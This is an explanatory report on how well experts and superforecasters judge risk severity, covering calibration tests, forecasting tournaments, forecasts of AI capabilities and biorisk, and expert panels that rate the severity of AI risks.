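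However, experts differ by more than chance. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If experts differed only by chance, the real panels would resemble the shuffled ones, but in 42 of 49 studies the real panel's average calibration score was above the median for its shuffled versions. The lasting differences may come more from a habit of giving ranges that are too narrow than from a lack of knowledge. But knowledge seems to matter too. In an experiment by Cooke and Goossens, teachers at a technical training institution were better calibrated and more informative on technical questions than their students.

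### Test questions about severity

The method assumes that people who do well on the test questions will also do well on the real ones. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* could make the two very similar by testing experts on past changes in food prices before asking them about changes after Brexit. According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, the ideal test question has an answer that nobody knows yet but that will become known later.

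For some severity ratings, good test questions are easy to find. A hospital can ask nurses to rate past patients from their records at arrival, which is nearly the same task as triage. A software company can ask candidates to give a range for each flaw's CVSS score, using flaws that the Special Interest Group has already rated, though this tests their agreement with the group rather than their ability to foresee damage.

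Test questions are much harder to write for a disaster that has never happened. An analyst can ask about its components, such as how fast a past epidemic spread or how long a power cut lasted, but someone who is well calibrated on these may still misjudge what happens when several systems fail together. Like the workshop questions, these component questions don't test how well someone judges the badness of a given loss. Test scores are therefore good evidence for choosing assessors of routine harms with recorded outcomes, but much weaker evidence for unprecedented harms.

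When no true answers exist, assessors could be tested on how well they predict other people's answers. A newsletter article, *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, reports that scoring forecasters on how well they predict the crowd's forecast identifies good ones almost as well as scoring them against actual outcomes. This works because the crowd's forecasts are fairly accurate. If the crowd is wrong about a disaster's severity, a person who shares its mistake will score well.

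*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) has a similar limitation. It checked whether experts who were further from the consensus also gave wider ranges, but the paper notes that this does not measure calibration against the truth. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the impact of an attack, than about probabilities, so testing assessors may matter most for severity.

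### What predicted accuracy in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments show more clearly which traits go with accuracy, because participants answer far more questions. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, organised one in which volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean nuclear test by a certain date. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed 743 people who had made at least 30 forecasts over two years. The average participant answered 121 of the tournament's 199 questions.

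The Brier score measures a forecast's error by adding up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. If someone gives an event a 75 per cent chance and it occurs, the score is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Participants averaged 0.30, while giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.53. Because people chose which questions to answer, the researchers compared each score with other participants' scores on the same question.

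| Trait, condition or behaviour | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reasoning tests, combined | 0.22 |
| Tests of political knowledge, combined | 0.22 |
| Questionnaire on open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | 0.17 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 |

*Signs reversed from the original, so that a positive number means greater accuracy.*

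Reasoning scores correlated with accuracy at 0.22, which means that of two forecasters, the one with the higher score is more accurate about 57 times in 100. For open-mindedness the figure is 53, the same as for experience among clinicians in the older mental-health meta-analysis. The forecasters were unusually good at reasoning, with an average on one puzzle test close to that of MIT students, so their narrow range of scores may hide part of the benefit.

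The strongest predictor of accuracy, how often people updated their forecasts, is of little use for choosing someone to make a single rating, since updating helps by letting people take account of later news. When Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast, the effect of updating disappeared, while the other associations remained strong.

The causal evidence is stronger for training and teamwork than for the other predictors, because researchers randomly assigned people to training and to teams. Chang, Chen and colleagues found in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent over four years of tournaments. Satopää, Tetlock and Mellers found that training, teamwork and the selection of top performers worked mainly by reducing noise, the random variation in people's judgements. In lens model terms, this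 resembles an improvement in consistency (Rs) more than in knowledge (G).

Reasoning, knowledge and open-mindedness together explained about 10 per cent of the variance in accuracy. Past performance is a better predictor. Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions, when people had answered 15 on average. Over the rest of the two years, the two groups remained more than half a standard deviation apart in accuracy. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2023) likewise describes past accuracy as the best predictor of future accuracy. The tournament's organisers used past accuracy to select the top 2 per cent of forecasters, who became known as superforecasters, for elite teams.

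How long a test has to be depends on how reliable its scores are. A standard formula predicts how reliability changes with length:

New reliability = m × old reliability / [1 + (m − 1) × old reliability]

Here m is the new length divided by the old one. The tournament scores had a reliability of 0.88. If we treat the tournament as a 121-question test, a ten-question version would have a reliability of about 0.38. Doubling the five marked answers in Wunder and colleagues' survey to ten would give 0.39. In both cases, luck would account for about 60 per cent of the variance in scores. A purpose-built test may be more efficient. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a preprint by Mark Himmelstein and colleagues, reports that a one-hour test explained 75 per cent of the variance in forecasters' accuracy.

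Who passes also depends on how the test is scored. Cooke describes two forecasters who each give probabilities of rain, from 5 to 95 per cent, for 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. The second is badly calibrated, because it never rains on the days this forecaster gives less than 50 per cent and always rains on the others. Yet the second has the better Brier score, 0.17 compared with 0.34. Someone like the second forecaster would be the better choice for deciding which flaws to repair first, and someone like the first for estimating losses.

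All of these tournaments tested judgements of likelihood. Good reasoning and training probably help people judge severity as well, but the tournaments don't show this.

### Why combining different ratings can help

Institutions often average the ratings of several assessors. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, discuss the wisdom-of-crowds effect, the tendency of an average estimate to be more accurate than the average individual. If we measure error by its square, this follows from algebra. Let t be the correct value, x one assessor's rating and m the panel's average. Then x − t = (x − m) + (m − t), and squaring both sides gives:

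(x − t)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

When we average this over the panel, the middle term vanishes, because the differences from the average add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives:

Squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the ratings

The spread is the average squared difference between each assessor's score and the assessors' average score. For the fax flaw, the three assessors gave scores of 5.0, 7.3 and 8.4, and the reference rating was 7.8. Their average score was 6.9, which is 0.9 below the reference, so its squared error is 0.81. This equals the average squared error of the individual scores (2.82) minus their spread (2.01).

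The panel's average was closer to the reference rating than the computer science student's rating was, but further from it than the other two members' ratings. Without that student, the average would be 7.85, almost exactly right. Removing the student reduces the spread by 1.70 but reduces the average squared error by more, 2.51. Diversity helps only if it increases the spread more than it increases the average squared error.

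The same weak assessor can improve a panel whose members all err in the same direction. Suppose two professionals had scored the flaw at 8.4 and 8.6, for an average of 8.5. Adding the student's 5.0 would lower the average to 7.3 and reduce the error from 0.7 to 0.5. Adding a third professional who scored it at 8.3 would reduce the error only to 0.6, although 8.3 is much closer to the truth than 5.0.

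Nobody knows the individual errors in advance, but we can calculate what to expect. If all members share a bias B, and their remaining errors have variance V and correlation ρ with each other, a panel of n people has:

Expected squared error of the average = B² + V × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n]

If three specialists have no shared bias, and their errors each have a variance of 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the expected squared error of their average rating is 0.67. Adding 97 more such specialists would lower it only to about 0.5. Three people from different fields would also reach 0.67 if their errors were unbiased and uncorrelated, with a variance of 2 each. A mixed panel of this kind would therefore do better than the three specialists as long as its members' typical errors were less than about 41 per cent larger.

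Adding people doesn't reduce the shared bias. If everyone overlooks the same danger and rates a risk two points too low, a panel of a hundred will also be about two points too low. The Swiss triage nurses and the six language models in earlier studies shared many of their mistakes. People with different professional backgrounds can still overlook the same things. *Assessing near term accuracy* reports that superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress.

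### Putting a panel together

A panel with a mix of skills can combine its answers to each part of a task instead of averaging the final scores. If the three assessors of the fax flaw had voted on each CVSS metric, the majority would have chosen "low" for privileges and "none" for user interaction, each time outvoting the one member who was right. The two errors cancel out, so the panel would have reached the correct score of 7.8 by luck.

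Giving more weight to members who do well on a particular part could prevent this if the test has enough questions about that part. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied the classical model to a mixed panel of language models answering exam questions in several subjects. With five test questions per subject, Cooke's weights gave 85.9 per cent correct answers, while a global set of weights gave 86.5 per cent. With fifty per subject, Cooke's weights did better, giving 87.4 per cent compared with 86.8 per cent for the global set.

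Panels can also combine subject knowledge with skill at estimating probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that few people have expertise in both AI development and the areas where it could do harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which domain experts make the estimates and superforecasters question the experts' reasoning during the discussion.

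The tournament results support this kind of discussion but not any particular mix of disciplines, because the organisers formed the teams at random. A fair test would compare single-discipline and mixed panels whose members had similar individual test scores. Otherwise, a mixed panel might do better only because its members were better assessors.

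## Specialists and generalist forecasters on dangerous AI capabilities

Superforecasters built their track records mainly on geopolitical questions, where the safest guess is often that little will change. AI changes much faster, and anyone who rates the severity of an AI risk needs to know what the systems can do. Researchers use the term "dangerous capability" for an ability that could contribute to mass harm, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores forecasts, has been asking specialists and superforecasters about AI since 2022, and the outcomes of some questions are now known.

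Some of these forecasts are about how well AI models will perform on a test. Others give the probability of an event whose severity is fixed in advance, such as an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Neither kind is a severity rating, but someone who is wrong about what a model can do will probably also misjudge how much harm it could cause.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

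By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results in AI:

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
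| Actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. The experts gave each result between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If unexpectedly fast improvement decided them all, they provide little more evidence than a single question, and the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

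The experts' advantage on AI may also reflect a general tendency to expect change in one's own field. On climate technology, where progress was slow, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with forecasts of $3.50 from the experts and $4.50 from the superforecasters. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The AI and climate experts were presumably different people, but both groups expected more change than the superforecasters did.

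Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Forecasters who expect little change score well on such questions, so overall accuracy in this tournament is a poor measure of who understands AI. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between the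 groups.

### Near-term accuracy and long-run risk

Near-term accuracy did not show whose views on long-run risks to trust, although the organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. With at most 169 people, a result of zero would be compatible with true correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction.

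Some large disagreements remain unresolved. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) lists the tournament's estimates of the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen will kill more than 1 per cent of the world's population by 2050. Superforecasters put it at 1.5 per cent and domain experts at 8 per cent.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The concerned participants, all domain experts, gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the gap between typical domain experts and typical superforecasters is probably smaller. The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. These may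 be a better test than questions chosen for other reasons.

### When models would match virologists

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, for which it had asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Of the experts, 59 per cent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24 per cent in biosecurity only and 17 per cent in laboratory biology only. Most had a doctorate. The institute had chosen them for their knowledge of biology and biosecurity, not of AI, though some had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity.

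The participants also estimated how the risk would change if models reached certain capabilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments.

| Situation | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| Models match the best team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
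| The same, with safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' estimates were similar. Most participants also agreed that models would not match the best team until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

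The biologists made this error despite their detailed knowledge of virology. They could judge how hard the questions were for a person, but the forecast also required knowing how fast models were improving, which people do not learn from a career in biology. The superforecasters' experience with other subjects did not help either. Still, everyone was answering the same question about a single test, so the result counts as one surprise rather than 68 separate failures.

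### Why the harm estimate remains unchecked

The result on the virology test shows that the capability forecast was wrong, but not that either risk estimate was. We can, however, check whether the estimates fit together. If p is the probability that models would match the virologists by early 2026, the date in the question, then:

Overall risk = p × risk with the capability + (1 − p) × risk without it

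If the overall risk is 0.3 per cent and the risk with the capability is 1.5 per cent, p can be at most 20 per cent, and it is that high only if the risk without the capability is zero. If the risk without it is 0.2 per cent, p is about 8 per cent. These values are approximate, because group medians need not be consistent with each other, as one person's estimates should be. The overall estimate therefore depended on the capability being unlikely to arrive so soon. Once it had arrived, the experts' figures implied a risk of 1.5 per cent, unless they changed their minds about what the test meant.

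Forecasters seem to have given the test less weight once models had passed it. After o3's result, a new panel of specialists and superforecasters again put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 per cent, under a slightly broader definition. The two panels may have differed in other ways. But the test, which models passed five years early, may also have been a weaker sign of danger than people had assumed.

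The outcome in 2028 won't settle whether 0.3 or 1.5 per cent was the better estimate of the risk of an epidemic that year. A year without an epidemic has a probability of 99.7 per cent under the lower estimate and 98.5 under the higher, so it would hardly favour either. It would take about 90 such years to favour the lower estimate by 3 to 1, even if the risk stayed constant. An epidemic in 2028 would favour the higher estimate by 5 to 1.

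### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The danger from a model depends partly on what people can do with its help, which question-and-answer benchmarks don't measure. Active Site, a nonprofit, tested this in a randomised trial in 2025. It gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete three core tasks related to producing viruses. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use language models.

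*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports predictions by 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Median prediction | Internet only | Internet and models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| All specialists (virologists and biosecurity experts) | 20% | 40% | +20 points |
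| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

*Share of novices who completed all three tasks.*

This time the forecasters expected too much from AI. The superforecasters came closest, and the virologists were furthest off. The virologists erred most in predicting how novices would do without a model. They expected 30 per cent to succeed, more than four times the actual share, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. They predicted how much the models would add almost as accurately as the superforecasters did. Specialists as a whole predicted a larger difference, which suggests that the biosecurity experts expected the most help from models.

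The ranking of the groups is uncertain because none of the differences between them was statistically significant, although the same order appeared in more than 75 per cent of the samples when Parry and colleagues repeatedly redrew the respondents at random. The trial's results were also imprecise because they were based on only five successes without models and four with them. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the group with models runs from about 2 to 13 per cent, so the superforecasters' 16 per cent is just outside it and the virologists' 40 per cent is far outside.

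Accuracy was again only weakly related to estimates of harm. The 15 most accurate respondents, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, put the risk of an outbreak at 0.18 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for all respondents. This difference is small compared with the range of the middle half of all estimates, which ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent. Of the 65 people who answered a second time after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

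The trial tested models from mid-2025, and later models may help novices more. Respondents expected 7 per cent of novices using models to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent if it were repeated in 2030.

### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) allows a more direct comparison between AI specialists and generalists. *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks.

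The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports few differences between the forecasts of experts and superforecasters in the first three surveys, and no systematic differences among the four kinds of expert. If computer scientists and economists give similar forecasts, their errors will also be similar. However, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between individuals and the other half to each person's own uncertainty.

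Several of the panel's capability forecasts have already proved too low. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 per cent of the hard problems on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader noted in a comment on the article that the model had solved five problems out of 15, so a single problem changes the score by almost seven points. The result is therefore noisy, but the forecast for 2030 was still too low if a model could reach it within weeks.

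Mathematics was a bigger surprise. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the famous Millennium Prize problems by 2040, or about 6 per cent a year if spread evenly over the period. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about a year after the survey. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that more than 1,000 published AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024, had given a median date of about 2054 for a result of this kind. Although they were specialists in the relevant field, their estimate seems to have been nearly three decades too late.

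Todd compared recent forecasts with what happened and concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, while AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd had argued for fast progress before joining the panel and chose which forecasts to review, so the sample is not neutral. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

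### Superforecasters revised more

The gap between superforecasters and experts has since narrowed on some questions. In April and May 2026, panellists repeated a forecast from the previous summer about how important a technology AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

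Superforecasters now expect some capabilities sooner than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster chose 2028 and the median expert 2030 as the year when a model will succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Both groups expected models to manage tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. A model reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

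In the earlier tournaments too, forecasters who updated often tended to be more accurate, so superforecasters may be more useful for ratings that an institution revises regularly than for a single rating in an unfamiliar field. So far we know only that they changed their forecasts more than the experts did, not whether the new forecasts are more accurate.

Superforecasters also came closer than experts or the public on when AI would outperform them on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasts with human ones. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public 2033, according to *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute estimated in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*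 that the two were roughly level. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable every month. The institute acknowledges this weakness.

Some of the panel's forecasts can never be checked independently. For example, panellists were asked when most of them will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, so their answers can be checked only against the panel's own later opinion. *Introducing LEAP* also originally presented 23 per cent as the probability of rapid AI progress. The institute corrected the wording because the figure was panellists' prediction of the share of the panel that would later choose that scenario.

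### People who follow AI closely

Forecasters who specialise in AI can be accurate about benchmarks over a short period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, most of whom found the survey through a newsletter or social media. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every human job by 2030.

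| Measure | Starting level | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
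| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

*The organisers raised some starting levels a few weeks after the survey opened.*

Forecasts of FrontierMath scores allow a rough comparison between LEAP's panel and Epoch AI's survey. Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, predicted 32 per cent by the end of 2026, a more optimistic forecast than most panellists gave. Epoch AI's respondents had started forecasting months earlier, yet their median of 40 per cent for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right. However, people who expect fast progress will do well in any year when progress is fast, whether or not they understand it better. Within the survey, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, so near-term accuracy again did not favour one long-run view.

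These forecasters did less well when a question combined AI with another field. The median forecaster gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, which it did. One such event proves little, since events with a 30 per cent chance happen fairly often. But Epoch AI found from the written explanations that many forecasters had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help. These AI specialists may have misjudged the use of AI in biology, just as the biologists had misjudged the progress of AI.

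Whether they were wrong depends on the standard. Someone who doubted that models would help novices would look wrong by OpenAI's rating, which is the company's own judgement of what its models could enable, not a measure of harm. The same person would look right by the Active Site trial, which found no significant benefit for novices from the models of mid-2025.

Errors in these forecasts can also cancel out, as they can in a CVSS score. A forecaster might expect a capability five years too late but also overestimate how much it would help a novice. The resulting estimate of harm for a given year could be about right. There is no outcome to compare it with, so only separate questions about each step would reveal the mistakes. Superforecasters did best on the laboratory step and domain experts did best on the benchmarks of 2022, but each comparison rests on a single trial or a few related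 questions.

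## Expert panels that rate the severity of AI risks

Governments and companies often ask panels of experts how much harm AI could do. Nobody can check the experts' answers yet, whereas researchers can score a forecast about a benchmark within a year or two. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks, ranging from toxic content and fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals.

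The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer privately, see a summary of everyone's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own ratings. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

### Spreading 100 points over five levels

For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely each level was by 2030. The researchers described the levels for ten kinds of harm, including these three:

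| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
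| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The points are probabilities, so the "severity" score combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. Experts rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new AI-specific protections. In the second scenario, they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

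Experts gave dangerous capabilities a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5 under business as usual. On average, they put the chance of catastrophic harm at 21.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4), falling to 12 per cent with pragmatic efforts. Weapons and cyberattacks had the same mean severity, with a 21.0 per cent chance of catastrophe, as did competition between AI developers or states, with a 16.6 per cent chance. Experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 risks.

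### How the same mean can hide different beliefs

An invented example shows why risks with the same mean can have different chances of catastrophe.

| Points given to each level | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 5 | 15 | 28 | 30 | 22 | 3.49 |
| Expert A, after moving 5 points | 5 | 15 | 28 | 25 | 27 | 3.54 |
| Expert B | 3 | 13 | 33 | 34 | 17 | 3.49 |

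Moving five percentage points of probability from "severe" to "catastrophic" raises expert A's mean severity by only 0.05, or just over 1 per cent, because the calculation treats every step on the scale as equal. The steps differ greatly in the number of deaths they represent. If a substantial event kills 50 people, a severe one 10,000 and a catastrophic one 2 million, expert A's expected number of deaths is about 443,000 before the move and about 543,000 after it, a rise of 22 per cent. Expert B, who starts with the same mean severity as expert A, expects about 343,000.

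A panel can therefore seem to agree on severity while disagreeing about catastrophe. In Saeri and colleagues' study, typical severity scores were close to "substantial", but experts gave sharply different probabilities for the top level. If all 120 experts who claimed knowledge of dangerous capabilities rated that risk, its confidence interval implies a standard deviation between them of about 27 percentage points (4.75 / 1.96 × √120), which is larger than the average of 21.5 per cent. Since nobody can give a probability below zero, many of the experts must have given figures well below the average and a smaller number much higher ones.

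The interval shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average opinion, not how close that opinion is to the truth. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They also say that their estimates broadly agree with those on forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. By that standard, a forecast of 2.2 per cent would agree with an estimate of 21.5 per cent.

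### What counts as a catastrophe

Some of the disagreement may come from the rating scale. If we value each life at $10 million, a million deaths equal a loss of $10 trillion, 100 times the financial threshold for a catastrophe. Two experts with identical beliefs about the future could therefore give different ratings because one thought of deaths and the other of money. The researchers acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that irreversible authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

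The financial scale also has a gap. In a pilot test with six experts, the threshold for a catastrophic loss was $10 billion, which some risks already exceed every year. The researchers then raised it to $100 billion but left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level.

One panellist asked whether to rate the total harm or only the harm compared with a world without AI. The example was a formula for estimating kidney function that is less accurate for some groups of patients, who may then miss out on a transplant and die waiting. If doctors would otherwise use an expensive blood test that the patients' insurance didn't cover, the same people might miss out anyway. An expert who counts every death would give a higher rating than one who counts only the additional deaths, even if they agree on the facts.

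### Who could join the panel

To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial research contributions on AI risk or governance. Of the 272 people, 269 met the first condition and 228 met both. Panel members then chose the risks they knew about and rated the severity of only those. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the study, describes a panel that included professors, government policymakers, risk managers at large companies and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes.

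A two-year minimum is a reasonable way to exclude beginners, since the medical studies suggest that people learn most early in their careers, but it does little to identify the most accurate people among those who qualify. Research output has somewhat better support as a criterion, because publications on the exact subject correlated with accuracy in some forecasting studies. However, the panel's criterion covered work on AI risk in general.

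Letting experts choose their own fields has the weakest support. Self-rated expertise added little information about accuracy among the 196 vulnerability scorers. The AI experts made 2,296 claims of relevant knowledge across the 24 risks, an average of more than eight each. Sixty per cent claimed it for AI's lack of transparency and 12.5 per cent for environmental harm. Some may know eight of these subjects, especially since the risks overlap, but nobody tested their knowledge.

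Self-selection can also push the ratings up or down. Of 826 people invited directly or nominated by colleagues, 163 completed the survey. Others joined through targeted outreach or nominated themselves on a public form. Suppose three-quarters of all qualified experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5 per cent and the rest put it at 40 per cent, for an average of 13.75 per cent. If the more worried quarter are twice as likely to take part, the panel's average will be 19 per cent. Recruiting a larger panel in the same way would narrow the confidence interval, but the average would still be too high.

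Saeri and colleagues raise this possibility and add that experts may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in. They chose specialists anyway because they thought generalist forecasters would know too little to distinguish between 24 technical risks. This is a fair reason to choose people who know the subject, but it doesn't show that the specialists' probabilities are accurate.

### Differences within the panel

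The article reports severity ratings for the panel as a whole and does not compare people by experience, research output or employer. The data are public, but some of these groups are too small for a useful comparison. Only three people qualified without the required work experience, and only nine said they worked for a leading AI company. If those nine claimed knowledge of dangerous capabilities as often as everyone else, about four of them rated that risk. With a standard deviation of 27 points, the average of four ratings has a standard error of more than 13 points, so only a very large difference from the rest of the panel would be detectable.

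One question allows a rough comparison between specialists and the whole panel. Every expert saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth on this question but twentieth for severity among experts who claimed to know about this risk. The specialists may have had a more realistic view of the harm, or the others may have been thinking of effects that the severity scale doesn't capture well.

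The article also doesn't report how much the severity ratings changed between rounds. In later rounds, experts saw charts of everyone's answers, the written comments and, at least for some questions, an AI-generated summary of those comments. The survey also filled in each person's earlier answers automatically, which saved time but made leaving a rating unchanged the easiest option. Stable ratings would therefore be weak evidence that people had reconsidered their answers and decided to keep them. If the ratings had moved closer together, the cause could have been better reasoning or deference to the majority. In the workshops with scientists, Burgman and colleagues knew the correct answers, so they could tell whether revised answers were better.

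### Rating the parts of a scenario

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, published in December 2025 by researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, breaks a risk into steps instead of asking for one overall rating. For a cyberattack, the basic calculation is:

Yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of its steps, such as getting into a network and then avoiding detection. Suppose 20 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, the three steps of the attack have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and a successful attack costs the victim $2 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If an AI model raises the probability of the second step from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected damage rises to $30 million a year.

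The researchers first estimate the risk without AI, relying heavily on historical data, and at least one specialist reviews the figures. They then show a group of experts benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty, usually five for each part of the scenario, and ask what the value would be if attackers had a model that could reliably solve a given task and all easier ones, but usually failed at harder ones. Experts also receive historical rates, incident reports and descriptions of similar past attacks. The AI panel's members had only definitions of the risks, each other's comments and what they already knew.

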